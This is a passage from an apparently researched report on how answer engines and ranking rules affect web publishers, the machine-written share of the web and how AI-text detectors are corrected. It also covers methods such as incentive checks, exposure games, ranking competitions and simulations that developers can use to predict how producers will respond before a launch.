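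In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) trace the bias to training. Before the systems were trained on examples of relevant pages, they showed no consistent preference. Training them on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search questions and answers, shifted their rankings towards machine-written text in every setting tested. Training on machine-written text produced a strong bias towards it.

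*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that neural retrievers pick up this preference from their training data. The passages marked as relevant differ from the others in style as well as substance. A retriever can learn the style as a shortcut, and machine-written text has more of that style. Older systems that match words show no consistent preference, according to the research summarised in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

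If training causes the bias, developers can reduce it by changing the training data. But companies don't publish how they train the search systems behind their answer engines, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT or Copilot has the bias. Where it exists, a writer could rise in the rankings by having a model paraphrase an already good article. Each paraphrase that enters the next round of training data could strengthen the bias.

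### Lost visits

Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary 1% of the time.

This comparison was observational. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question, and people might have clicked less on those anyway. If the summaries caused the whole difference, they would have reduced clicks from 15 per hundred searches to 13.7, or by about 8%, because about 18% of searches produced one at the time. If half of searches produced one, clicks would fall by 23%. Losses could vary widely between sites, from almost nothing for one that people look up by name to far more than the average for one that mostly answers simple questions.

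Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately* quotes a BBC article that mentions dozens of reports of losses of 30 to 70%, depending on what people search for. Google rejected this research as flawed and said web traffic fluctuates for many reasons. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google to websites were roughly stable from year to year, and that people who clicked were less likely to come straight back.

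Reid and the publishers could both be right, since the total can stay stable while some sites have large losses and others gain. But Google published no figures that would let anyone check. The older measurements are also becoming less useful as Google keeps changing its search page. In WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a 2026 interview, Germain called the present a "middle period" and said the changes Google had announced were rolling out slowly.

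### Lost production

A publisher can lose some visits and still have reason to produce new articles, as long as they make a profit. In the content-farm example, a careful article costs $300 and earns $10 per thousand visits, so 40,000 visits bring a profit of $100. If the article loses 20% of those visits, it still makes $20. If it loses 30%, it loses $20, and the publisher has no reason to commission another. Production can therefore hold steady while traffic falls and then drop suddenly. Careful articles disappear before filler does, because a $2.25 filler page with 1,000 visits would still make $4.75 after losing 30% of them.

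Stack Overflow is different because its visitors write the content. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, there is no public question and answer for other people to find or later models to learn from. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the others. The remaining posts were no better or worse, judging by users' votes, and experienced members cut back as much as new ones, so people weren't just giving up on trivial questions. This is the clearest evidence that an AI product reduced what people contribute in public, though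 it concerns a chatbot that at first had no web search and cited no sources.

On Wikipedia, the loss of visits is better established than the loss of production. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. It blamed AI answers and the popularity of social video, and warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers and donors. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) offers a sign of lost production, but only for some articles. Among newly created, popular articles, those similar to what ChatGPT would have written lost more views and edits after its release than the others did.

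News publishers have lost visits, and some have cut staff. Outbrain's successor noticed the lost visits when its widgets began to earn less. In May 2025 Business Insider announced that it would lay off about a fifth of its employees, partly to withstand sharp drops in traffic. But it was also adopting AI in its own work and leaving some lines of business, so the number of jobs lost to answer engines is unknown. Counting original articles over time, both at publishers that depend heavily on search and at those that don't, would be more informative than layoff announcements.

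Publishers can also keep producing articles but withhold them from the engines. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that publish misinformation do. An engine's sources may therefore get worse even if newspapers publish as much as ever.

### Could payments keep producers going?

Peyronnet's model gives a rough idea of how much an engine would have to pay to keep the best publishers. If the engine keeps 80% of the value and the other parameters are the same as earlier, every publisher with quality above 0.5 blocks it. The best publisher, with quality 1, earns 0.2 if it stays and 0.4 if it blocks the engine, so a payment of 0.2 would be enough to keep it. If the engine paid every publisher 0.2 per unit of quality, all of them would stay.

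The engine could afford to pay publishers. Suppose their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The engine keeps an average of 0.3 per publisher if it pays and everyone stays, compared with 0.1 if it doesn't pay and the better half leave. A company that understood this would pay without a court order, and some have signed licences. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years.

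This is harder in practice than in the model. A pancake blogger can't negotiate with OpenAI as News Corp can, and would need a collective licence or a standard price. When several AI companies can use the same article, each would rather let the others pay for it. Payments also have to cover the cost of new work, whereas the model deals only with whether publishers will share what they already have.

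The engine also can't measure quality directly. Paying for each citation instead would give sites a financial incentive to get cited, whether or not their content is good. For example, a firm that ranked itself first in its own list would earn money every time an engine cited that list.

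## How much of the web is machine-written, and has it become worse?

Estimates from 2026 of the machine-written share of the web range from a tenth to a half, mainly because the researchers counted different things. A high share wouldn't by itself mean that the web had become worse.

### What each study counted

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web about once a month. They checked the text with Open Pangram, a free AI-text detector from the company Pangram. It flagged 10% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot as written or substantially edited by AI. Many of the other pages were too old to involve AI, and among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

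Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, also used Common Crawl, but covered every language and sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to August 2026. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that about 24% of the remaining pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimated share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

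*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites, counting a site as machine-written only if a model had written most of its informational text with little human input. A site whose owner writes the drafts and has a model polish them doesn't qualify. Of the sites first archived in early 2026, 20.9% were machine-written, compared with 7.3% of the whole sample, which goes back to 2020. The study also collected Bing's results for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, and 13.6% of the sites it could classify in those results were machine-written.

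Two other studies looked only at new material. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract search traffic, found that 49.9% of English articles published in the first quarter of 2026 were mainly AI-generated. The share had stayed near half since early 2025. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, by Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), sampled one page from each of thousands of sites newly added to the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, about 35% of the sampled pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

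| What the researchers counted | When | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Pages of any age and language with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| The same, in English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| New English websites, one page from each | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Websites first archived that half-year, judged as a whole | Early 2026 | 21% |
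| Websites in Bing's how-to results, judged as a whole | 2025 | 14% |
| New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

### New pages and old pages

Graphite found a plateau while Visokay and colleagues found an acceleration, and both can be right. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of an archive every year, and machines write 20% of the new pages in the first year, 40% in the second and 50% from then on. The machine-written share of the whole archive then rises from 0 to 4%, then 11%, 19% and 25%. The biggest jump comes in the third year, when the machine-written share of new pages levels off.

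The three figures for recent material also cover different pages. Graphite included only articles with a publication date and markup that identifies them to search engines as articles. Site owners who add this markup probably care more than most about search traffic, and so have more reason to produce articles in bulk. The 35% from Bestvater and colleagues includes pages from early 2023, when few people were publishing AI text. It is also based on the 10 to 15% of pages that carry a readable date, which Pew Research Center acknowledges aren't a random selection. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so an automated site with 26,000 posts counts the same as a site with only a few pages.

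Graphite suspects that the plateau happened because publishers found that AI articles did badly in search. It would be encouraging if publishers had responded this way, but this is only a guess. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now mix human and AI writing. Graphite didn't test how well its detectors handle AI drafts that a person has rewritten, so a shift towards such articles could also look like a plateau.

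### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Detectors often disagree about which pages are machine-written. Pew Research Center reran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the results matched the free detector's on 96% of them. But both detectors classified most pages as human-written, and the published statistics imply that only about half of the pages flagged by at least one detector were flagged by both.

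A share can still be accurate if the researchers know how often the detector is wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages it catches, and its specificity is the share of human-written pages it correctly leaves alone. The correction is:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the share of pages the detector flags minus its false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags human-written pages. The denominator is how often it flags machine-written pages minus the same false-alarm rate.

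In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 10% of all pages, including 40% of the machine-written ones and 1% of the human-written ones. The true share of machine-written pages is (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.09 / 0.39, which is about 23%. As a check, if 231 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, the detector catches 92 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the other 769, for a total of 100, or 10%.

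The answer depends heavily on the detector's sensitivity. If it caught 80% of machine-written pages, the true share would be only 11%. The correction hardly matters when errors are rare. Graphite's three detectors averaged below 2% on both kinds of error in its own tests, and correcting for that lowers its estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%.

False alarms are easier to measure than misses. Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, so nearly every flag was a mistake. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human-written test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in these snapshots and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. To measure misses, they needed texts that a machine had definitely written. Open Pangram caught 72% of the English texts in one large collection of these, but only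 36% of the texts in other languages in another collection.

Their statistical model applies the correction separately to different kinds of page and allows for one change in the detectors' accuracy after 2021. It gives a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, but the real uncertainty is wider. Assuming constant accuracy raises the estimate to 27.7% but fits the data much worse. In a small trial that let the false-alarm rate drift gradually, estimates ranged from 9% to 22%. The result depends on how much drift the researchers allow, because the model can't reliably distinguish a rise in machine writing from a rise in false alarms.

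Bestvater and colleagues got a lower figure for English pages than Visokay and colleagues, 10% compared with 33%, mainly because of how the teams treated pages with little text, such as login pages, rather than because of correction. Both teams used Open Pangram, and Visokay and colleagues calculate that it would flag 13 to 19% of English pages if they put back the pages with little text. Bestvater and colleagues also seem to have used a stricter setting, since theirs flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. A stricter setting raises fewer false alarms but misses more machine-written pages.

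### Judging a site from 15 pages

A detector that is too unreliable to classify a single page can still classify a whole site, because the same person or model has often written most of it. If a detector flags 80% of machine-written pages and 5% of human-written ones, checking one page per site misses a fifth of machine-written sites. Checking 15 pages and requiring at least eight flags misses about 0.4% of them and almost never mislabels a human-written site.

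This assumes that the mistakes are unrelated, which isn't quite true. The system built by He and Govindan wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible. The system's detector, Binoculars, looks for text that a language model can easily predict, and the Bible appears many times in models' training data. Checking more pages of the same site wouldn't correct that mistake.

Even so, checking more pages per site greatly improved accuracy. The system feeds the spread of a site's page scores into a simple classifier instead of counting flags. He and Govindan tested it on sites from 2014, and on copies of such sites in which a model had rewritten the main text from a short description. With one page per site, it missed about 15% of the machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human ones. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12%. Leaving out short pages, lists and boilerplate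 also helped a great deal.

Such a low false-alarm rate matters when machine-written sites are rare. If 5% of sites are machine-written and the system catches them all, a false-alarm rate of 1% means that about one in six flagged sites is human-written. At a rate of 0.12%, about one in 45 flagged sites is.

The method has two weaknesses. It needs 15 usable pages per site, and only about 9% of the sites that He and Govindan drew from Common Crawl had that many, so it leaves most sites unclassified. Binoculars is also out of date. The system caught nearly all the sites that He and Govindan made with the website builder Wix in 2025, but it missed all 67 that they made in September 2026, just after Wix had overhauled its AI. The share of machine-dominated sites peaked at 25.0% among those first archived in the first half of 2025 and then dipped, possibly only because the detector missed text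 from newer models.

Pangram's commercial detector recognised every page that He and Govindan tried from the new Wix sites. But running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. They therefore present their figures as minimums.

### Where the growth is

Most of the growth in machine text is on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted web domains into six tiers by PageRank, Google's original link-based score. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of domains, such as those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. These tiers hold 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the increase in machine text since December 2021, somewhat more than their share of pages. Machine text appears on 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier and 11.6% in the highest.

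Government and university sites have changed much less than .com sites. In August 2026 the estimated machine-written share was 29.5% on .com pages, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Since December 2021 it had risen by 27 points on .com, 5 on .edu and 4 on .gov. Bestvater and colleagues found the same order, with Open Pangram flagging about 1% of .edu and .gov pages in 2026. Differences in language and page length explain little of the gap between .com and the .edu and .gov sites.

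One explanation is that commercial sites have more to gain from extra pages. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as advertisements or a service for sale, on 80% of machine-dominated sites and 60% of other sites. The machine-dominated sites were less likely to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% compared with 8.6%), which suggests they rely more on one-off visitors, as the content farms did.

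Some sites are effectively content farms. One advertising account collected the income from 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author. Another 32 sites carried no advertisements. They linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings, so the sites' owners can profit even if nobody reads them.

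Some existing sites also appear to have become more machine-written. He and Govindan compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites. On 14% of the sites, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed that result. Some old addresses have also been taken over by new owners. The site cgs.org once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a non-profit, and later hosted generic blog posts on topics from the weather to tattoos. Any links that still point to an old address could help the new pages rank.

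### Have accuracy and variety fallen?

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about AI text. They drew 33 monthly samples of new English web pages, from August 2022 to May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, then discarded pages with too little text. For each month, they calculated how much of the sample was AI-generated or AI-assisted and checked whether other properties of the pages rose or fell with that share.

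A language model picked out up to five factual claims per page, and 50 paid checkers looked for evidence for or against them. The share of claims they found false didn't rise with the AI share; the correlation was −0.19, which was not statistically significant.

This was a weak test, though. Each person checked claims from five articles, so the study covered at most 250 articles, or about eight a month. Suppose that 10% of claims on human-written pages are false, and 15% on machine-written ones. If the machine-written share rose from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would rise only from 10% to 11.75%. With about 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically shift the monthly rate by 5 points, so a study of this size would detect the rise less than one time in ten. The slightly negative correlation is some evidence against a very large increase in errors, but the study could easily have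 missed a moderate one.

The other tests also had limited power. With 33 months of data, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to be significant, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.47. The correlation for writing style was 0.24, in the direction of pages becoming more alike, so the researchers found no significant evidence that style had become more uniform but couldn't rule it out. They also found no significant change in the number of links to other sites or in how repetitive pages were.

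The study did find that pages became more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56) as the AI share rose. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were, scoring 0.070 compared with 0.053 on a scale where 0 means unrelated. Both scores were low because two random web pages rarely have much in common. The average score for positive tone was about twice as high for AI pages as for human pages.

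AI may not have caused all of this. Monthly correlations can't separate AI from anything else that changed over the same three years. Machine-written sites are also more often commercial, and commercial sites tend to sound cheerful whoever writes them. Comparing AI and human pages of the same type would be a fairer test.

Other researchers have found signs that people are using a less varied vocabulary. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of news sentences and compared its endings with the originals to find the 20 words it overused most in each language. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became more common in news writing in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, their use rose by an average of 15%, while a set of comparison words became 4.5% less common. In 24 languages, the overused words included verbs meaning "emphasise"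 or "highlight".

Bestvater and colleagues found something similar on English web pages. Since 2023, em dashes have roughly doubled, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" have nearly tripled, though they are still rare. Dolezal and colleagues could have missed such habits because they measured style by comparing the three-character sequences in pairs of pages. In a survey for the same paper, 83% of Americans leaned towards agreeing that a uniform voice was replacing individual writing styles, perhaps because they had noticed a few conspicuous phrases.

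This vocabulary evidence doesn't measure accuracy, and an article that overuses "emphasise" can still be good. Some of the clearest evidence of lower quality comes from books. Those containing AI text had lower ratings on average, though readers may still have benefited from having more books to choose from.

### Machine-written is not the same as bad

A detector estimates whether a person or a model wrote a page, not how good the page is. Open Pangram can flag a doctor's advice because she used a model to correct her English. It can also pass a page about burnt carpet written by a freelancer who had never repaired one. In the retrieval experiment by Yu and colleagues, the competent machine-written pages were correct more often than the real web pages they drew on.

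The effect on readers also depends on what the machine-written pages replaced. Readers lose nothing if a content farm replaces its freelancers with a model that writes the same thin articles, but they may lose a great deal if a machine-written site takes the place of a local newspaper that closed. Counting machine-written pages doesn't distinguish these cases. To do that, researchers would have to judge the quality of old and new pages on the same subjects without knowing who or what wrote them.

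### What exists and what people read

People may also see much less machine-made material than exists. On Deezer, AI tracks were close to half of new uploads but at most 3% of streams. Web pages show the same pattern, but milder. Visokay and colleagues describe an imaginary surfer who follows links at random. The surfer would spend 30% of their time on the top tier of domains, which has about 4% of the pages, and 21% on the lowest tier, which has 38%. Combining these shares with the estimates for August 2026 suggests that 16 to 21% of the pages the surfer saw would be machine-written, compared with 24% of all pages.

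Many readers reach sites through a search engine, and those who follow links don't do so at random. Bing did little to keep machine-written sites out of its results in 2025. For 44% of He and Govindan's how-to questions, at least one of the top ten results led to a machine-dominated site, and such sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the rest. Graphite says another of its studies found that AI articles were largely absent from Google and ChatGPT. The two findings could both be true, since they concern different search products and different kinds of page. But the audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity found that answer engines do cite some AI text.

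Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human-written ones, but it didn't measure this. The Bing figures don't measure this either, because they show which links people could have clicked, not which ones they did.

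## How could developers predict the supply response before launch?

A developer choosing a scoring rule has to predict what producers are likely to do, because the pages they will write to suit the rule don't exist yet. Counts of machine-written pages come too late to inform the choice. Prediction methods range from a table that takes an afternoon to a trial with real producers that takes months.

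### A written incentive check

Suppose a company is planning an answer engine that recommends household products. Its testers preferred recent pages and ranked lists, so the engine scores pages out of 100 and gives points for both. It usually cites pages that score at least 65. Before launch, a developer lists everything that raises the score, how much work it takes a producer to do each thing properly, and the easiest way to get the same points.

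| What raises the score | Points | Doing it properly | Cheapest way to get the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date within the past month | 30 | $150 to recheck the products | $0: a script changes the date |
| A ranked list of ten products | 25 | $1,000 to test them | $2: a language model writes the list |
| Links from well-known sites | 20 | Years of good work | $200: the owner buys links |
| Photographs of the products in use | 15 | $50 to take them | $4: an image generator makes them |
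| A price for each product | 10 | $20 to look them up | $1: software copies them from shops |

The engine gives a page with a recent date, a ranked list and prices a score of 65, whether the publisher does all three properly for $1,170 or fakes them for $3. A company that fakes them can also put its own product first at no extra cost.

Every rule has a cheapest route to the top, so the check is more useful for comparing rules than for rejecting them. If the developer reassigns the 30 points for dates to links, no page can reach 65 without links, and the cheapest route now costs $202. If a citation is worth $60 to a producer, faking a page no longer looks profitable.

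But one set of links can support a whole site. An owner who spreads the $200 over 1,000 pages pays 20 cents a page for links, and the cheapest route falls to $2.20 a page. Content farms gained in the same way from a single well-linked home page. The new rule also shuts out honest newcomers, who can score at most 50 until other sites link to them.

The check can fail because the list is wrong. Developers know what they programmed an engine to reward, but they may not know what a neural ranking model has learned to reward. The page features that Chen and Koudas measured explained very little about which pages ChatGPT cited, so a check based on them would have missed most of what mattered. To find out what a model rewards, developers can change one feature of a page at a time and see whether the page's score changes. The check also doesn't show how many producers will choose the easiest way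 to raise their scores, or what the results will look like once they have.

### Exposure games

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, propose calculating where producers will end up. Many recommendation systems describe each user and each item by a list of numbers, called a vector. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. In an "exposure game", each producer chooses the vector of one item and tries to get as much of the users' attention as possible. An item's share of a user's attention is

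exp(score / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(score / τ) over all items.

The number τ, or temperature, sets how strictly the system follows its scores. When τ is near zero, almost all the attention goes to the item with the highest score. A higher τ spreads attention more evenly. This can represent exploration, in which a system shows people items other than its best guess to learn about those items.

Suppose half the users like only pancakes, represented by the vector (1, 0), and half like only waffles, (0, 1). Ten producers all make general breakfast pages, (0.71, 0.71), so each gets 10% of the attention. When τ is 0.1, a producer who switches to pancakes gets 34%. If the ten then divide evenly between the two dishes, anyone who goes back to general breakfasts gets about 1%. When τ is 1, the first to switch to pancakes gets only 9%, so nobody specialises.

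Real audiences are too complicated to work out by hand. Hron and colleagues looked for equilibria numerically:

1. They trained a recommendation system on real ratings, which gave them a vector for each user.
2. They started 10 or 100 producers at different positions.
3. They calculated which small change would gain each producer the most attention, and moved all the producers a little in those directions.
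4. They repeated this until the producers had almost stopped moving.
5. They threw out any result that failed a mathematical test for whether a producer could still gain from a small change.

The procedure finds points where no producer gains from a small change, though one might still gain from a large change. It was run ten times for each trained system because a game can have several equilibria, or none.

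The audits used film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and music data from 13,698 LastFM users. On both datasets, producers gathered at a single point when τ was 1. At lower values only some did, and Hron and colleagues suspect that their method caused part of this partial clustering by moving all the producers at once. More exploration led to less variety, although one might expect it to help unusual content find an audience.

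The audits also showed which users producers would target. When the system described each user with 50 numbers instead of three, the content in equilibrium favoured men more strongly. Men made up 71% of the MovieLens users.

Hron and colleagues present this as an audit to run before launch because ordinary experiments on users are poor at measuring effects on producers. Producers take time to adapt, and they are hard to assign to separate groups without restricting who sees their work. An audit needs only the trained system and some computing time, and developers can use its results to decide what to fix or watch for.

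The model's main weakness, for the cases in this report, is that it leaves out quality. Every item's vector has the same length, so a producer can choose a subject and an audience but can't pad a recipe or do more research. The model also assumes that producers know what everyone else is doing and can put their content exactly where they want it.

Yao and colleagues offer their model of how much creators post as another audit of this kind. The model always has exactly one equilibrium, so it gives a definite prediction. In it, more exploration usually leads creators to post more. That result is compatible with the audits by Hron and colleagues, because creators could post more videos that are also more alike. Neither model could show both effects, because Yao's fixes each creator's subject and Hron's fixes how much each creator makes.

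Yao and colleagues adjusted exploration separately for each user in a simulation with 1,000 users and 200 creators based on MovieLens. This raised their measure of welfare by over 20% compared with almost exact matching. But the measure adds half a point for every unit of content, good or bad, so a developer worried about filler would need a different measure.

### Ranking competitions

A developer can also have people compete under the rule and see what they write. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, ran such a competition with 52 students. Each student wrote texts of up to 150 words for three of 31 search queries, usually against four others. After each of the eight rounds, the students saw everyone's texts and the ranking, but not the ranking formula, and could revise. Higher rankings earned a better course grade.

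The losers gradually made their texts more like the winners'. When a previous loser was about to win, Raifer and colleagues could often predict which one from the changes in its text, without using the formula. They classified 87.8% of texts correctly as winners or losers, a substantial improvement on the 75.3% they would have got right by predicting that every text would lose.

Copying the winner is sensible when the ranking is the only clue to the formula, but it can spread accidental features. Goren and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, tested this with 100 students in 240 competitions of five rounds each. In some competitions, the researchers put a text of their own at the top whatever its score:

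- When the planted text was very short, averaging about 30 words, the students shortened theirs sharply over the first four rounds.
- When it was off the topic, far fewer judges rated the students' later texts as relevant. For a query about the history of Barbados, for example, the planted text was about two pirates.
- When it avoided the words in the query, students removed those words from their own texts, even though they knew that search engines reward them. They started putting them back in the last round or two, probably because removing them hadn't helped.

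Developers should look at which pages will rank first on launch day. If those pages happen to be short or off the point, producers may copy those flaws even if the formula doesn't reward them.

Repeating a competition between people for every version of a rule is slow, so researchers have begun to use AI authors. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) tested an automated author in competitions between pairs of students. In *CSP* (2025), Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues built a simulator in which language models do all the writing. They gave four copies of a small Llama model different personas and compared them with groups of four students from an earlier competition.

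The models' texts were more alike than the students'. After seven rounds, an average of 3.8 of the four student texts were still distinct, compared with 3.75 or 3.6 of the AI texts, depending on the prompt. The models' winning texts were also cleaner. Judges checked winning texts for spam and keyword stuffing, with five judges for each student text and three for each AI text. Out of every three judges, an average of 2.05 to 2.15 approved a student's text, and 2.3 to 2.7 approved a model's. In longer competitions between five AI authors, quality seemed to fall slightly over 30 rounds.

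The results depended more on which model wrote the texts than on the ranking formula. With Google's Gemma 2, only about half the texts were still distinct by the end. A developer comparing two formulas could therefore miss a difference between them because of the model used. It would be safer to use several models and trust only the differences that appear with all of them.

The models standing in for producers may also be worse at ranking highly than real producers will be. *RLRF* (2025) cites earlier work in which models given a few examples could match people over a single round. *RLRF* trained models on feedback from the ranker itself, and these beat models given only examples.

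This research mostly excludes the behaviour a developer would most want to find. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) explains that its field concentrates on changes that do not lower a document's quality. Raifer and colleagues penalised keyword stuffing. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which studies how to rewrite pages for answer engines, instructs its model not to invent quotations or sources, an instruction that a producer who wanted to fake a product test would leave out. A company could instead look for weaknesses in its ranking rule by paying search consultants to reach the top by any legal means, then having other people rate the winning pages without seeing their ranks.

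### Simulated producers

*CHASE* (2026) had AI authors running on GPT-5.4-mini rewrite documents in six subject areas for 20 rounds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which stayed the same throughout, ranked the results, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged their quality. Over the rounds, the features that the ranking rewarded became worse predictors of judged quality.

This is close to the evidence a developer needs, because it measures quality separately from ranking. However, the judge is also a language model and could favor some of the same features as the ranker. The effects also varied widely between subjects, so a rule that passes a test on recipes might fail on financial advice.

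Larger simulations also include an audience. CreAgent, a 2025 system, uses language models to play both the creators and the viewers on a platform like YouTube, according to *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of the field. Developers can use such a system to test a recommendation rule over a long period without exposing real users to it. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) uses a simulated platform to study what happens when some creators start taking advice from AI. These creators might attract more viewers, but they might also all follow the same trend at once.

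A simulated creator has no real expenses, so it has little reason to prefer a $3 page to a $1,170 one unless the developer gives it a budget and charges it for research, filming and editing. The developer still needs the prices from the incentive check to do this. Models trained to be honest may also refuse to use tricks that some real producers would use.

Simulations are hard to validate. *Beyond Static Testbeds* describes a simulated platform where merchants reply to customers, and reports that the simulation reproduced brand loyalty and the tendency of popular items to grow more popular. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because many different models would produce the same patterns. Testing a simulation on a past case is also difficult, because a language model that "predicts" longer videos after YouTube's 2012 change may only be repeating articles from its training data.

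Older simulations avoid that problem by giving creators simple rules instead of language models. In *T-RECS* (2021), a randomly chosen creator started out about equally likely to make any kind of item and ended up making a much narrower range. Developers can see exactly why this happened, but these creators can use only the tricks that the programmer included.

### A limited launch

Developers can test a new system on some real producers before launching it fully. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes live experiments with a system that finds 200 suitable viewers for each new video, on a platform where creators upload more than four million videos a day. The experiments divided both viewers and creators into groups to measure effects on creators. One of the main measures was the number of creators active each day, which would show whether creators were leaving but not whether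 their videos were getting worse. To measure quality, a company would also need people to rate videos from both groups of creators without knowing which group each video came from.

A small trial can miss a large response because it gives producers little reason to adapt. Suppose it costs a producer $100 to adapt to a new rule, and adapting would bring in $500 if the rule applied to the whole audience. If the company tries the rule on 5% of users, adapting brings in only $25, so a sensible producer ignores it. The company sees no gaming in the trial and launches the rule to all users, and the producers then adapt.

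The company could apply the rule to the whole audience in one country or language, as Google did at first with its 2022 update, so that producers there have the full incentive to adapt. But countries may differ, and some creators take years to adapt. A limited launch can also do lasting harm, because good producers who give up during the trial may not return.

### Would any of this have worked?

No published study seems to have recorded a forecast before a launch and compared it with what producers then did. Hron and colleagues point out that researchers rarely get access to the private platforms where they could test their models.

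*Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) comes closest to an outside check. It compared real changes to web pages with behaviour in student competitions. Some of the changes followed the same patterns, but the researchers had no concrete evidence that the pages' owners were trying to rank for the queries in the study. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that people and AI authors both copy winners, which suggests that the finding is robust within competitions. Neither result shows that a competition can predict the response to a particular product.

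One can still ask which methods would have had a good chance of catching the earlier cases.

| Case | Good chance of catching it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Content farms | An incentive check comparing cheap and careful articles | An exposure game, which leaves out quality and cost |
| Clickbait in widgets | An incentive check that includes what each visitor earns | A ranking competition without bidding |
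| Longer YouTube videos | An incentive check on the cost of an extra minute | A launch lasting a few weeks |
| Outrage on Facebook | A competition between real social media teams | A simulation with polite AI authors |
| Companies ranking themselves first | An incentive check, or paid consultants | A launch to a small share of users |
| Fewer posts on Stack Overflow | A model of how much people contribute | An incentive check that looks only for gaming |

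Hindsight makes the incentive check look better than it is, because anyone applying it to a past change already knows what to put on the list. The check might also have flagged rules that turned out to be harmless. To estimate how often that happens, researchers could ask people to apply it to descriptions of old ranking changes, some harmful and some not, with the names removed. Lesser-known changes would make a better test, because people might recognise the famous ones.

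Still, ordinary experience online was enough to foresee some of the responses. Provocative posts start arguments in the comments, so Facebook's developers could have guessed that giving posts points for comments would reward provocation.

### What if costs change after launch?

A forecast that is correct at launch can be wrong three years later if pages become cheaper to produce. Suppose a citation from the answer engine is worth $15 to a producer, and a freelancer charges $50 for a passable ranked list. With copied prices, the cheapest page costs $51, which is more than the citation is worth, so the rule looks safe. Once a language model can write the list for $2, the page costs $3 and the rule fails because producers can profit from the citation.

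The developer didn't need to know when that would happen. By the same calculation, the rule stops being safe once a passable list costs less than $14. A company can write down that threshold at launch, check prices every few months, and have another rule ready. It can also run the competitions and simulations as if writing were free, to see the worst case.

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, Goren and Tennenholtz warned that language models such as GPT-3 would make it easier for publishers to write pages that ranked first and influenced what others wrote.

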